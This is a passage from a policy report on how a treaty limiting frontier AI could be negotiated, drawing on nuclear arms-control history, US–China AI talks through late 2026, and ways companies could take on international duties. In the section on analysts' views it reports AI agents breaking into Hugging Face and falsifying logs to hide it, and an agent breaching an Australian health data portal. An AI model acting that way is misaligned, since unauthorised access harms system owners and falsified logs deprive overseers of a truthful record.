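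British and French forces caused a different problem because they belonged to allies of one side. The Soviet Union argued that equal limits for the two superpowers would leave it outnumbered, since British and French missiles could also reach its territory. During the SALT I talks, it claimed a right to build more missile submarines if America's allies did, but the United States rejected this claim. In December 1982, during the INF talks, Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut his medium-range missiles in Europe to match the British and French total, usually given as 162. The United States refused because it would have had no comparable missiles there. The Soviet Union dropped the demand in 1986, and the two sides signed the INF Treaty the following year. The dispute was one of several reasons the talks took 72 months.

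Three more states became parties to START I after its text was finished, and one of them, Ukraine, bargained over joining. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained on its territory, and Russia would not exchange ratifications until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament approved START I with conditions that the United States and Russia would not accept. Two months later, Ukraine's president agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, security assurances and American aid.

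China weakened the INF Treaty without being a party to it. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, while China built a large force of them. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. When the United States left in August 2019, its formal reason was a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty, but American officials also cited China. It is hard to tell whether the United States would have left over China's missiles alone.

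China also declined the first Trump administration's invitation in 2020 to three-way talks on a successor to New START, on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia said that Britain and France should take part if China did. Washington and Moscow extended the treaty in 2021. China turned down three-way talks again in 2025, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The war in Ukraine and Russia's suspension of inspections probably hurt the chances of a replacement at least as much as China's absence did.

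Outsiders matter more as limits fall. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and New START allowed 1,550. China had roughly 600 by 2025, equal to 10 percent of the START I limit and 39 percent of the New START limit, although the treaties counted only certain warheads. A low cap on AI training would also make outsiders matter more, because many more countries could exceed it than could match the frontier.

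### Two powers first, then the rest

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main example of a core-first sequence. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise not to hand them over. The superpowers negotiated the treaty in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which they chaired jointly.

Third states delayed even the two-power stage of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Washington and Moscow submitted rival drafts in August and September 1965. The main obstacle was an American plan to share control of some nuclear weapons with NATO allies, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to get the bomb. The American and Soviet chairmen began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had tentatively agreed on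 the central promises by the end of the year. The United States then spent months answering its allies' questions about the text. It passed the questions and answers to Moscow, which did not challenge them. On 24 August 1967 the two powers submitted separate but identical drafts.

These drafts left the article on safeguards blank because the two powers still disagreed about inspections. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes how other states changed the text over the following ten months.

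| Issue | Two-power position in August 1967 | Outcome in 1968 | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | No agreed text | Non-nuclear states accept international inspection, negotiated singly or as a group | West European states with their own inspection system |
| Disarmament | General wording in the preamble | An article committing all parties to negotiate in good faith | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
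| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Italy and West Germany |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Nothing in the treaty | A separate UN Security Council resolution | Non-nuclear states |

The United States also offered in December 1967 to let international inspectors into its civilian nuclear plants, because other countries feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. That month a Soviet diplomat warned that the non-nuclear states were uniting against the superpowers and that only a month or two remained to settle the inspection article. The Soviet Union accepted the American wording in January. One delegate told the ENDC that the draft had by then grown from eight articles to eleven.

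The two powers made concessions mainly where they had little to lose. The disarmament article has no deadline, and they did not accept India's demand for a freeze on their arsenals. In March 1968 the American delegate explained to the ENDC why the latest draft left out other countries' proposals, including Nigeria's request for a firmer commitment on peaceful nuclear energy. The General Assembly received a seventh version on 31 May and endorsed it on 12 June with 95 votes in favor. Sixty-two states signed it on 1 July.

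Some of the most important states were not among them. India had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers submitted their joint draft in March, according to *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defense research institute IDSA. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Argentina and Chile followed Brazil in staying out. France and China joined only in 1992. Still, American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons, and only five more have built them since. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this.

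The Biological Weapons Convention went through the same sequence more quickly. The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the Geneva committee finished its work on 28 September, according to UNODA. Tuzmukhamedov records in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* that the General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none. States agreed on it more easily because it had no inspection system and few of them wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons program.

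### Treaty terms, side payments and threats

The text of the NPT was only part of what the two powers offered. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the whole arrangement as a series of purchases. The nuclear powers wanted other states to give up the option of building a bomb, and how much they had to offer each state depended on how badly it wanted to keep that option. Thompson and Verdier's trade-off between one uniform treaty and many separate deals applies here. The powers give up the least if they write modest terms into the treaty, add separate deals for states that need more, leave out states that would demand too much, and use sanctions to discourage others from staying out.

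Suppose the powers value each new member at 6 and each negotiation costs them 1. Nine states would join for a payment of 1, three for 4 and one for 12. Paying twelve of them 4 each under a single treaty would cost 49, including the negotiation, and twelve separate deals would cost 33. A treaty paying all twelve 1 each, plus separate deals giving the three reluctant states another 3 each, would cost 25. The powers would leave out the last state because its price is twice what they think its membership is worth.

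Past cases fit this pattern reasonably well. Sweden could have built a bomb but gave up the option on the treaty's terms alone. South Korea needed more persuasion after it announced in the 1970s that it would buy a French plant able to separate plutonium. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country, and the purchase fell through. Threats failed with India. The National Security Archive recounts that Canada warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1967 that refusing to sign could endanger Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation. She replied that with China and Pakistan as neighbors, she had to keep the nuclear option open.

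Verdier tested the argument on 157 countries with a Cox model, the method Moser and Rose used to study trade talks. The table shows the change in a country's chance of ratifying the NPT at any given moment, other things equal.

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbor | −41% |
| Formal defense guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Income per person well above average (one standard deviation) | −35% |
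| The years 1977–91, when nuclear suppliers were divided | −50% |

The guarantee result does not hold for members of the Rio Pact, the defense treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, and Verdier has no ready explanation. The number of states that had already joined also made no noticeable difference, which is a reason not to assume that other countries would join a US–China agreement simply because many already had.

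The last row of the table covers the states that sold nuclear fuel and equipment, which formed a group to restrict exports after India's nuclear test in 1974. The group soon split. The United States, Canada and Australia wanted tight rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build plants for customers. The group did not meet for thirteen years, so states outside the treaty had less to lose by staying out. The chance of ratification halved during this period, but the estimate only compares those years with the rest, so it cannot separate the effect of the split from the effects of other events at the time.

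### AI designs that start with the leading powers

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines the same three methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any state could join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face economic sanctions, and members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all non-members. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

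Most countries train no frontier models, so on Verdier's reasoning they should need little inducement to join. But the draft would also affect much smaller projects. Within 120 days of the draft taking effect, each member would have to place every set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors on site would also have to approve in writing any permitted training run above the monitoring line of 10^22 operations. A country with a modest national AI program might object to these requirements more than to a ban on frontier training. India could be especially difficult to recruit because China, whose bomb it cited in 1967, would have a veto over its AI projects.

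Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a much larger core of 33 states, made up of China and the members of NATO. A negotiation that large would lose much of the speed that a two-power start is supposed to offer. Finke also assumes that some weaker countries stay outside, and asks how the signatories could leave the agreement if one of those countries caught up.

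In Finke's main example, a country that was well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. Developers have completed a frontier data center in as little as four months, so Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice. The signatories could then restart their programs in time to stay ahead.

But a short notice period also makes an agreement easier to exploit. In 1968 a State Department analyst pointed out that a country in the NPT could lawfully develop most of what it needed for a bomb, then withdraw and build one quickly. A party to an AI agreement could similarly collect chips and staff for permitted work and then leave. Finke's four-month figure is also based on the assumption that the signatories cannot predict or prevent the outsider's purchases. If they could control the supply of chips, the notice period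 could be longer.

### Chip-supplying states as enforcers

Controlling the supply of chips would also require the help of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If one of them kept selling to countries outside the agreement, the two powers would lose their strongest threat and know much less about where new chips went. The split among nuclear suppliers began this way, with governments that opposed proliferation but also wanted the sales.

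These states would therefore have more bargaining power than most. The United States and China could go ahead without Brazil or Nigeria, but they would need the suppliers if they relied on chip controls. The suppliers' companies would probably lose business under a cap on training, so their governments would have reason to ask for compensation or a seat on the governing council. Washington has influence over them because it is bound by treaty to defend the Netherlands and South Korea, and Verdier's results suggest that such guarantees help bring states into an agreement.

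Taiwan needs a different arrangement because China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would be harder to negotiate because China would be one of only two governments approving surprise inspections, and Taiwan might see Chinese access to its chip factories as a security threat.

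The two powers would probably do better to consult the suppliers before agreeing on a text, as Washington consulted its allies in early 1967. This would slow the first step but make an essential supplier less likely to hold out later.

### Two powers making rules for everyone

Governments that fear dangerous AI may still object to rules made by the United States and China. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council's two initial members must agree on every action, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Other states may be invited to discussions but have no vote. The NPT drew similar objections in 1968, when Italian officials spoke of "second-class status" and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty.

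The objection also matters in practice, because inspectors need help from local authorities, and a government that thinks the rules were forced on it may not look very hard for hidden chips. It could also press for a rival process at the United Nations, which has its own AI bodies.

Scher and colleagues' main reply is that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the countries able to stop it shouldn't wait for every country to consent. This will persuade only governments that already accept the danger. A better reply may be that the two powers would also be limiting themselves. The AI draft applies the same training ban to all its members, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The two leaders would give up the most under the ban, but they would keep their existing models and most of the world's AI chips, so a long freeze would also preserve their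 lead.

Another reply is to share power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the institute's proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a conference in which each party has one vote. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto. Eight members could therefore outvote both the United States and China, and neither country is likely to accept that. A compromise might give each of them a veto over changes to the training limits and give the elected members a say on budgets, inspections in third countries and access to AI services.

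An expiry date would also give other states some influence. Italy and West Germany won a 25-year term for the NPT, so its members had to meet in 1995 to decide its future. More than 170 states took part in the decision to extend it indefinitely. Finke recommends a fixed initial period for an AI agreement, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries that disliked the original terms would then know when they could reopen them.

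### How much time the second step adds

The superpowers used the core-first sequence for at least four treaties. Besides the two already described, they used it for the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and the Environmental Modification Convention, which bans hostile manipulation of the weather and the environment.

| Treaty | Two-power draft | UN endorsement | In force | Draft to endorsement (months) | Draft to force (months) |
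|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 24 Aug 1967 | 12 June 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 10 | 30 |
| Seabed Treaty | 7 Oct 1969 | 7 Dec 1970 | 18 May 1972 | 14 | 31 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 5 Aug 1971 | 16 Dec 1971 | 26 Mar 1975 | 4 | 44 |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 21 Aug 1975 | 10 Dec 1976 | 5 Oct 1978 | 16 | 37 |

The median time from the two-power draft is 12 months to UN endorsement and 34 months to entry into force. If talks between the United States and China opened in January 2027 and took 18 months, a wider group would adopt the text between November 2028 and November 2029. It would take effect between January 2031 and March 2032.

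These figures are probably optimistic for a verified AI agreement. The superpowers chaired the committee that reviewed all four drafts, and three of the treaties required little or no international inspection. The NPT required it, but each country negotiated its own inspection agreement afterward. In the 2023 forecast described earlier, richer states took an average of 9.4 years after joining to bring those agreements into force.

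However, the two powers would not have to wait for everyone else. The 1963 test ban took effect among its three original parties within about two months of signature, and other states could join later. If the United States and China did the same, the second step would delay only the limits on other countries. The most important delay would then be the time it took to bring in the next few states able to reach the frontier. Scher and colleagues think the closest of them might need only a couple of years to catch up, whereas France and China took 24 years to join the NPT.

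## Has AI diplomacy moved faster between two powers or among many?

Talks on AI between the United States and China have produced less than talks among larger groups, and not clearly sooner. In the three years after November 2023, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and twice endorsed human control over certain military decisions. These are political commitments, and none limits the development of frontier models. Larger groups concluded a binding treaty in about two years, but China took no part and the treaty exempts most AI research.

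### The US–China talks since 2023

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Months since first summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks | 0 |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | No joint text | 6 |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | 12 |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | No confirmed agreement | 30 |
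| 19–25 Sept 2026 | Trade officials, then Trump and Xi, United States | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | 34 |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Understanding on military AI, as described by the United States | 36 |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Next round of the dialogue | Unconfirmed | 36 |

Talks between the United States and China began reasonably quickly. President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the officials met in Geneva six months later, but not again before Biden left office. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either side did so.

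The next official dialogue on AI appears to have taken place in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. China's commerce ministry called it the first held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides.

Some websites have claimed that President Donald Trump and Xi signed an AI "safety pact" in Beijing that May. Later events make this unlikely. In September the two governments were still setting up a dialogue. As that month's summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had ended without a formal AI agreement.

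Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of the summit's results. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that the White House had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

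The speed of this agreement depends on the starting point, as it did for the Cold War treaties. Bessent focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and the announcement followed about six days later. That was 34 months after Biden and Xi first agreed to discuss AI. The channel is also less developed than the Cold War hotline it was modeled on, which took ten weeks to negotiate. Ten weeks after the White House announced the AI channel, neither government appears to have published terms for using it.

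### What happened in November

The second round of the dialogue may not have taken place on time. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese authorities responsible for it. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

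Taiwan's United Daily News then reported that the two sides had fixed the next round for 27 November. It also gave the deadline as the fourth quarter, which would allow the meeting to take place in December. There appears to have been no public confirmation by 4 December that the round took place. China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within days, so a week of silence is mild evidence that the meeting was delayed, though the two sides could also have met quietly.

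Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second commitment is much narrower, because it would not cover most of the many small decisions that armies make with the help of software.

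Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from a Czech news site, also raises the question of whether human involvement means that a commander approves a whole operation in advance or confirms each strike. The American side has not explained which it means, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," which could apply to any use of AI.

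The Shenzhen understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the White House included the 2024 statement in its written account of the Lima meeting. A government accused of breaking the Shenzhen understanding could reasonably reply that it had never agreed to those words.

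### What analysts want from the talks

Most analysts VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen summit wanted a working system for reporting incidents, and none expected the two powers to negotiate comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This had already happened between companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

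According to Triolo, before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that required major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Only this second step requires bilateral negotiation. The domestic reporting systems could take much longer to set up if they required new laws.

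Two Brookings Institution researchers disagreed slightly about where to set the threshold. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson divided incidents into deliberate attacks and accidents during research, including unexpected behavior by a model. Her second category could cover a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone. Reporting such cases would give more warning, but it would also reveal more about what a country's leading companies were building. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The same conflict between transparency and security slowed nuclear inspections.

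Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for a small agenda on political grounds, saying the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much interest in freezing their current positions. He still saw value in a dialogue that helped both governments understand the risks and built some confidence between them, but he would leave any larger agreement until the American lead had grown.

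Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted talks to begin with how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Abiri (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, would go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release testing was also on Bessent's list for the dialogue, so the two governments may be willing to discuss it. But exchanging test methods is much easier than agreeing that a model should not be released if it fails a test.

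A two-power channel would also leave out other countries that an incident harms. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The announced US–China arrangement would not require either side to warn a third country in such a case.

### What larger groups have agreed

| Process | Start | Outcome | Months | Parties | Effect on frontier development |
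|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023, summit announced | 1 Nov 2023 | 5 | 28 states and the EU | Political commitment, no limits |
| Council of Europe convention | Apr 2022, first session | Adopted 17 May 2024 | 25 | 57 states and the EU | Binding, but exempts most research |
| UN scientific panel | Sept 2024, agreed in principle | Established Aug 2025 | 11 | 193 states | Advice only |
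| EU AI Act | Apr 2021, proposed | In force 1 Aug 2024 | 39 | 27 states | Binding duties, no cap on training |

The quickest multilateral text came from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The British government announced the summit in June 2023, and five months later the European Union and 28 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration recognized that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation on research, but it didn't require any government to stop or slow anything.

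Later summits included more countries and moved away from that focus. Governments met in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The summits produced a text every six to twelve months. However, each host could change the subject, and a government could decline to endorse a declaration without having to withdraw from a permanent organization.

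The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its 46 members negotiated the treaty with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and ministers adopted the treaty 25 months later. The process took about 54 months if counted from the first meeting, in 2019, of an earlier committee that studied whether such a treaty was feasible.

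The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does little about frontier development. It excludes national defense, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and generally does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a very capable model and keep it in its own laboratories without falling under most of the treaty. Governments may also choose how to apply the principles to private companies. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them a year after it opened for signature in September 2024.

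The United Nations has more members but a weaker mandate. In September 2024 its members agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and they settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy, and both bodies cover only non-military AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The August 2025 resolution scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

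Only the European Union has put binding duties on frontier developers across many states. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the law. But the Act does not cap training, and the EU could pass it only because its members already shared a legislature, courts and majority voting. It is a closer precedent for the domestic reporting that Triolo described than for a treaty between rivals.

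### Faster, or only thinner?

The fairest comparison is between agreements of the same legal form. Among political commitments, the Bletchley Declaration took five months with 28 states, while the US–China statement on nuclear weapons came a year after the two leaders agreed to discuss AI. The incident channel took less than a week by one count. None of these required a government to change much, so they are weak evidence of how long a serious limit would take. The Council of Europe needed 25 months for a binding agreement, and the United States and China have not opened formal talks on the text of one.

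The two-power results also contain less. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, covered more risks than anything the two have agreed on alone. Their Shenzhen understanding on military AI exists only in separate oral and official accounts. Nine months earlier, at a summit in Spain on military uses of AI, about 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a written set of principles, but the United States and China, the two countries whose behavior matters most, did not.

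The main argument for the two-power track is that a modest channel the leading powers used could prevent more harm than a detailed convention that one of them never joined. For example, a Chinese official who learned early that a cyberattack came from an American company's runaway agent might not treat it as an act of war. The September agreement could prove the most useful of these results, but only if the governments decide what to report and keep answering when relations are bad.

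### The same two parties at different speeds

The number of parties cannot explain why the US–China talks sped up and slowed down, because there were always two. Officials took six months to hold their first meeting and another 28 months to hold a second. If they did meet on 27 November, the third came about ten weeks later. Who held office in Washington and how often the leaders met did change. Every joint result in the chronology came with a leaders' meeting, and the one session that officials held separately, in Geneva, produced no text. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and were due to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

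Having only two parties does let leaders meet several times in a year and revive a stalled subject within days, which 193 governments can't do. But it also makes the talks easier to stop, because a dialogue between two governments ends when either loses interest. By contrast, the UN appointed its scientific panel over American objections, and the Council of Europe's convention remained open to other countries whatever Washington decided.

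Washington has sent mixed signals about how much regulation it wants. At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation," according to VOA. He also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are consistent if he meant national rules in each country, as he may have. But that would leave little for a treaty to cover.

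Competition over chips continued alongside the diplomacy but did not stop it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced AI chips and on renting them to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. On the day of the meeting, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed a series of recent American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition," which may be true of a promise that requires neither side to give up any capability, but a cap on training would directly affect competition.

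Divisions inside one government can also slow a narrow agreement. After the September summit, Beijing revealed that the two militaries were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Its subject is close to that of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and both militaries know ships and aircraft far better than they know frontier AI. Their officials met in Washington at the start of November and in Shanghai later that month, but differing views within the American administration slowed progress, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

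The AI dialogue is especially exposed to trade disputes because it is part of the trade consultations. Under Biden, China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva. The subject has since moved to Bessent and He, senior officials who meet often and can bargain across many issues, but a breakdown over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too. On 25 November, two days before the reported date of the second round, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20 percent tariff on China. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the two governments were still negotiating an extension.

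## Can AI companies be parties to an international agreement?

AI companies cannot be parties to a treaty, but they can take on international commitments in other ways. Governments can pass treaty duties on to them, let them sign a companion agreement or accept a public pledge from them. Companies can also sign a contract that outsiders enforce through arbitration. One such contract was signed 19 days after the disaster that prompted it. However, neither that contract nor any other precedent involved rival powers limiting a technology they both wanted.

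### Why a company's promise is not a treaty

The Vienna Convention of 1969 applies to treaties between states. A companion convention of 1986 covers treaties between states and international organizations, or between those organizations. Neither covers an agreement with a company. If the United States, China and OpenAI signed the same document, the two governments could have a treaty with each other, but treaty law would not govern OpenAI's promises.

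The leading case arose from an oil concession that Iran signed with the British-owned Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1933, after mediation by the League of Nations. Iran nationalized the industry in 1951, and Britain took the company's complaint to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Iran's declaration accepting the court's authority, ratified in 1932, covered only disputes about treaties that Iran accepted after the ratification. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

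The International Court of Justice, in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), disagreed by nine votes to five. It called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation." Britain had not signed it, and neither government could claim anything from the other under it. Neither the League's mediation nor the copy of the contract in its records changed this. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* (1952) argues that the contract still had international significance because of what was at stake for both countries.

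By the same reasoning, an AI company's pledge at a summit is not a treaty, even if governments arranged the summit or published the text. If the company breaks the pledge, no government can take another to the court over it. The company may still be bound under contract law or national law, and the four precedents below differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Duties that governments pass on to companies

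The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, but much of its routine work takes place at private factories. Each state must pass criminal laws that apply the convention's bans to everyone on its territory. Companies report their work with listed chemicals to a national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW. The OPCW then chooses sites to inspect. For common industrial chemicals such as phosgene, a plant must report if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit if it makes more than 200. An AI treaty could set similar thresholds for chips or training runs.

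The OPCW cannot fine a company that turns its inspectors away. Other states can hold the company's government responsible, and that government has to punish the company under domestic law. The penalty may be small. The 1998 US law set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection, which is a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

This is the slowest of the four forms. According to the earlier table, states negotiated the convention for 150 months, and national laws took more time. The United States joined in April 1997, passed its law in October 1998 and issued its rules for industry at the end of 1999, 32 months after the convention took effect. National laws might take less time for an AI treaty, because some American laws on frontier developers already exist. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane,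 2026), presents the frontier safety legislation of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework. But those are state laws, and a treaty would need a federal one.

Chemical companies had no vote in the talks, but they influenced the result. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections.

### Twin agreements for governments and operators

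Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global network of communications satellites, came closer to giving companies a formal place. Two agreements governed it, both opened for signature on the same day. Governments signed the first, a treaty called the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). Each government either signed the second, the Operating Agreement, or chose a public or private telecommunications operator to sign it. The United States chose the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had created.

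Under the treaty, governments met in an Assembly of Parties and operators in a Meeting of Signatories, and neither body could interfere with the other's powers. Operators provided the capital in proportion to their use of the satellites. National law governed the relationship between each government and its operator, so the US government could supervise Comsat's foreign dealings without asking the other members. Governments could take treaty disputes to arbitration, and operators could do the same with disputes under their own agreement.

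Governments opened the Intelsat talks on 24 February 1969, with 63 of the 68 member countries present, according to the Comsat newsletter article *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969). The texts opened for signature just under 30 months later, so Intelsat took about as long as SALT I. One of the main reasons for the delay was a company, Comsat. Under the 1964 interim arrangements, it managed the whole system and held about half the votes, and other members wanted to reduce its power. The final terms limited any one member of the governing board to 40 percent of the votes.

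The treaty took effect another 18 months later, in February 1973. Two-thirds of the countries in the interim arrangements had to join first, and together they had to hold two-thirds of the investment shares. A country counted only when it or its operator had also signed the Operating Agreement. Comsat's share was so large that the system could not begin without an American signature on both texts. Under the same rule, a reluctant AI developer could hold up a treaty that its own government had already ratified, unless the government signed in its place or chose another company.

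Operating agreements that operators sign alongside a treaty between states have worked for rivals as well as allies. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement*, the treaty by which the Soviet Union and its allies founded a satellite organization, now also provides for an operating agreement signed by operators that governments appoint. When Intelsat's members sold its satellites to a private company in 2001, they kept a small organization of states to oversee the company. Under the amended treaty, that organization has a legally binding contract with the company, which must keep serving poorer and more remote countries. A future AI agency could sign similar contracts with developers.

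Intelsat differs from an AI agreement in two large ways. Most countries had a single telecommunications operator, often owned by the state, while the United States and China each have several competing AI developers. Operators also wanted to join Intelsat because membership gave them a share in a profitable network, whereas a developer that signed a limit on training would give something up.

### A contract that outsiders can enforce

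On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. On 13 May, 19 days later, clothing brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The signing was quick partly because much of the work was already done, as with the 1963 test ban. The unions had drafted a similar agreement before the disaster, but only two companies had signed it by the end of 2012, and it needed four to take effect.

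The accord was a private contract, and neither Bangladesh nor any other government was a party. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to help make repairs affordable, require their suppliers to carry them out, and stop buying from any factory that refused. A committee with equal numbers from the unions and the brands, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, heard disputes first. Either side could then go to binding arbitration. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so a union that won a case could collect from a brand in the brand's home country.

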